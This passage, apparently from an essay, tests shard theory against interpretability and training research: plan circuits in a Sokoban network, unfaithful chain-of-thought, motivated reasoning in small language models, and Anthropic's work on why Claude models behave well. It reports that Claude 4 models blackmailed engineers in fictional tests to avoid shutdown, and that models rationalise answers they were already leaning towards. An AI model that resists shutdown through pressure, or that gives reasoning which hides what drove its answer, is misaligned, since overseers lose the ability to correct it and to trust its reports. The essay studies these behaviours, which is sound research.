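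Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a network of the same design builds its plans. Some channels have high activations at squares where a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. Certain weights extend each route one square at a time, the way a push would move the box, so they amount to part of a learned model of the game. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and remove it.

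When two routes leave the same square in different directions, their activations suppress each other. Taufeeque and colleagues built a puzzle with two equally good routes, and the one with slightly stronger activations suppressed the other within a couple of steps. When they cut the connections that carry this suppression, both routes stayed active. They found the same mechanism in four other networks they had trained from different starting points.

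The Sokoban network comes closer to bidding than any of the other experiments. Positive and negative activations favour or oppose possible courses of action, competition selects one, and the competing routes rely on the same model of how boxes move. But these routes are different ways of doing the network's only task, whereas the baby's juice-shard and adult-shard favour routes to different things. The sharing is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the network's design applies the same weights at every square, whether or not training would have produced that.

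Even here, the strength of the activations would not be enough to predict the choice. The network tends to take shorter routes, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that a short route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner, not because it gets a larger score for being short. They used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. If people's plans develop in a similar way, a weak shard could win because its plan is finished first, which no formula for adding up finished bids would predict.

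The network can also avoid some contests. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, it stores the later move in a separate set of long-term channels until the earlier one is finished. Two values that call for different actions can sometimes both guide behavior this way, one after the other.

The maze network may also plan. In the forum exchange about it, one of the study's authors thought such a network could hardly learn explicit search, because its design makes search awkward. The Sokoban networks are better suited to search because they run the same layers several times before each move. But Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without that repetition, closer in design to the maze network. Mini and colleagues found where the maze network represents the cheese's position but didn't look for representations of routes to it, so the question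 is open.

### Reasons for an answer that something else has fixed

Another kind of record is the chain of thought, the text a language model writes as it works towards an answer. Someone on the forum, starting from Chan's nine theses, asked whether such records should change people's view of shard theory. One participant replied that shard theory describes present language models fairly well, because they don't maximise any one thing and don't aim at reward, but expected more intelligent models, which reflect more on themselves, to start doing one or the other. The questioner wondered whether shard theory was meant to describe only an intermediate stage, before a strategic shard takes over. Nobody in the discussion examined a particular chain of thought.

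A chain of thought could help settle such questions only if it reveals what produced the answer, and often it does not. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 leading models and one model without the usual later training. Each model answered pairs of yes-or-no questions that differed only in order, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Models often contradicted themselves by giving the same answer to both, with plausible reasoning each time. In one example, a model changed its argument between the two questions in a way that let it answer "no" to both.

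The model probably leaned towards one answer before it reasoned. Alternatively, the wording of each question could have led it to retrieve different facts. That would be fragmented belief, like Jack's knowledge of who lives in apartment 23-H, rather than rationalisation. According to the paper, several lines of evidence favour rationalisation, though it doesn't trace the process inside a model.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that the effect of written reasoning depends on how strongly a model favours an answer to begin with. Models with a strong initial belief mostly gave the same answer whether or not they wrote out their reasoning. When the initial belief was weak, the reasoning more often failed to reflect how the model had reached its answer. So reasoning can leave the answer unchanged without misrepresenting how the model reached it, and vice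 versa.

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained something closer to a value than a lean towards "no" is. They gave a small language model choices between a reward now and a larger one later, or between a safe option and a gamble. They trained one copy to recommend taking the reward now and another to recommend waiting. Similarly, they trained one copy to recommend the safe option and another to recommend the gamble. Then they gave each copy a list of principles that called for the opposite of what it had learned.

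As training went on, the models followed the principles less and spent more of their reasoning explaining why the principles supported the option they had learned to prefer. A larger model rated the degree of motivated reasoning in each case from 1 to 5, and one of the researchers agreed with it to within a point in 46 of 50 cases. The effect appeared whether the model had learned to prefer safety or risk, so it isn't specific to impatience or daring.

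The woman's excuses became more frequent because they had led to cake. The models' excuses arose differently. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the principles were absent during training, so no reward could have strengthened excuses for breaking them. The models had probably learned from human writing how people defend a choice, and they used this when a preference they had acquired separately conflicted with an instruction. Similarly, a person with a new craving might already have excuses for it, learned from other people.

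The instructions may have encouraged this. They asked the model to say what it thought the right answer was before it went through the principles, which invites reasoning after the fact. When Howe and Carroll left out that request, motivated reasoning still usually increased, but less steadily. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) distinguishes asking a model to give its reasoning from asking it to defend a position. A model that must show how an answer it has already committed to fits a list of principles is closer to defending a position.

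Howe and Carroll's results also don't show how the excuses worked. A model that recommends the smaller reward might wrongly predict what waiting would bring, or it might predict the consequences correctly but describe the principles as favouring its choice. Asking it afterwards what reward each option would bring, and which option the principles favour, would help distinguish these possibilities. The results are equally consistent with a learned preference bidding against a tendency to follow instructions and with a single process that training has gradually changed, so they don't show that two influences compete.

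### When a trained value carries over

Shard theory predicts that a value will be strongest in situations like those in which it formed. Something similar happened with Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to the models' training in good behaviour, which consisted almost entirely of conversations. In the tests, the models acted on their own with software tools, and the good behaviour they had learned in conversation didn't fully carry over.

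Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways to reduce bad behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the tests, which reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

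Another set of examples did as well with one twenty-eighth of the text. In these, a person facing an ethical dilemma asked an AI for advice, and the AI, which had no tools and no dilemma of its own, gave a thoughtful answer. Kutasov and colleagues had a model revise each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, as the rate was 19% without that revision.

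The simplest reading of shard theory would have predicted the opposite order, because examples that closely resemble the tests should activate the same shards as the tests, and advice to a stranger should not. A shard theorist could answer that the model's values formed around concepts such as honesty or oversight, which come up both in giving advice and in deciding what to do. But if researchers can call two situations similar only after seeing a value carry over between them, the theory predicts nothing. It needs a measure of similarity that they can apply in advance, such as which of the model's internal concepts are active in both situations.

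These experiments are also an indirect test of shard theory's learning rule, because in most of them the model learned by imitating examples, not from rewards for its own actions. Kutasov and colleagues say they have seen similar effects with rewards.

Trained behaviour doesn't always carry over this well. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models directly on situations like their tests, the models did better on the tests but not on separate audits. Context clearly has a strong effect on what these models do. Shard theory predicts this, but so does almost any account in which a network learns from examples.

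The same experiments bear on personas, the characters that a language model can speak as. If each persona had its own beliefs and values, a model would resemble the older picture of dissociative identity disorder, in which each identity is sealed off from the others. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although it also behaved badly fairly often under its own name. Its training in good conduct was tied partly to the Claude character.

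However, what a model learns about other characters evidently affects the one it plays. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on made-up stories about AIs that behaved admirably, and the model then behaved better itself, though none of the stories were written to resemble the tests. In a larger experiment, training on such stories together with documents about the constitution reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

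These results are about behavior, and there is less evidence about beliefs. Kutasov and colleagues taught models the same facts about the constitution in two forms, as ordinary documents and as conversations in which the assistant stated them. Models that learned from documents recalled the facts better and invented fewer false ones. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the conversations also taught the models that the assistant tends to make things up when asked about this topic. If so, a model could store a fact and still speak as a character who doesn't reliably use it. That character would have limited access to a shared store of facts. A sharper test would correct a fact while the model spoke as one character, then check whether it still relied on the old version when speaking as another.

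### An experiment that could tell the accounts apart

None of these studies used an agent with at least two values and a model of its world that researchers can read and edit. Suppose an agent needs both cheese and water and lives in rooms with two levers, one that opens a gate to the north and one that opens a gate to the south. The levers' roles vary from room to room, so the agent has to try them to learn which gate each one opens. Its training includes predicting what it will see next. During training, most of its rewards come from cheese in blue rooms and from water in red rooms.

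The researchers first find the activations that carry the forecast "the left lever opens the north gate", using only trials where cheese is behind that gate. They then reverse the forecast and see which lever the agent pulls when cheese is behind the north gate and when water is. In a separate test, they put equal amounts of cheese and water behind the two gates and repaint the room from red to blue. The main accounts predict different combinations of results.

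| Account | Forecast about the levers reversed | Room repainted blue |
|---|---|---|
| Several influences that bid through a common model | Pulls the other lever for cheese and for water | Chooses cheese more often |
| Several influences with private models | Pulls the other lever for cheese only | Chooses cheese more often |
| Learned reactions to what it sees | Pulls the same lever as before | Chooses cheese more often |
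| One fixed ranking of outcomes | Pulls the other lever for cheese and for water | Chooses as before |

If the agent's behaviour changed with the colour of the room, that would show only that behaviour depends on context, which three of the four accounts predict. The evidence about the world model would come from the levers. The agent might also take blue walls as a sign of more cheese, so the researchers would have to confirm that its forecast of the amounts did not change with the colour.

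A further step would test how the influences combine. Suppose the agent chooses cheese 73% of the time. Weakening the influence that favours cheese lowers this to 27%, and weakening the influence that favours water instead raises it to 95%. In terms of log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing cheese, these figures are 1, −1 and 3. If the bids simply add up, weakening both influences together should give

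1 − 2 + 2 = 1,

so the agent should choose cheese 73% of the time again. If it chose cheese half the time, because two weak influences left it wandering, simple addition would be wrong. Mini and colleagues made two edits at once in the maze network and saw both effects, but they did not compare the sizes in this way.

Byrnes's account could pass all of these tests, since a single valence that added up the appeal of cheese and water would lead to the same choices as separate bids. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to track plans over time, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. A single signal that evaluates one thought after another should leave only one plan active at a time, but the Sokoban network often extended two routes at once.
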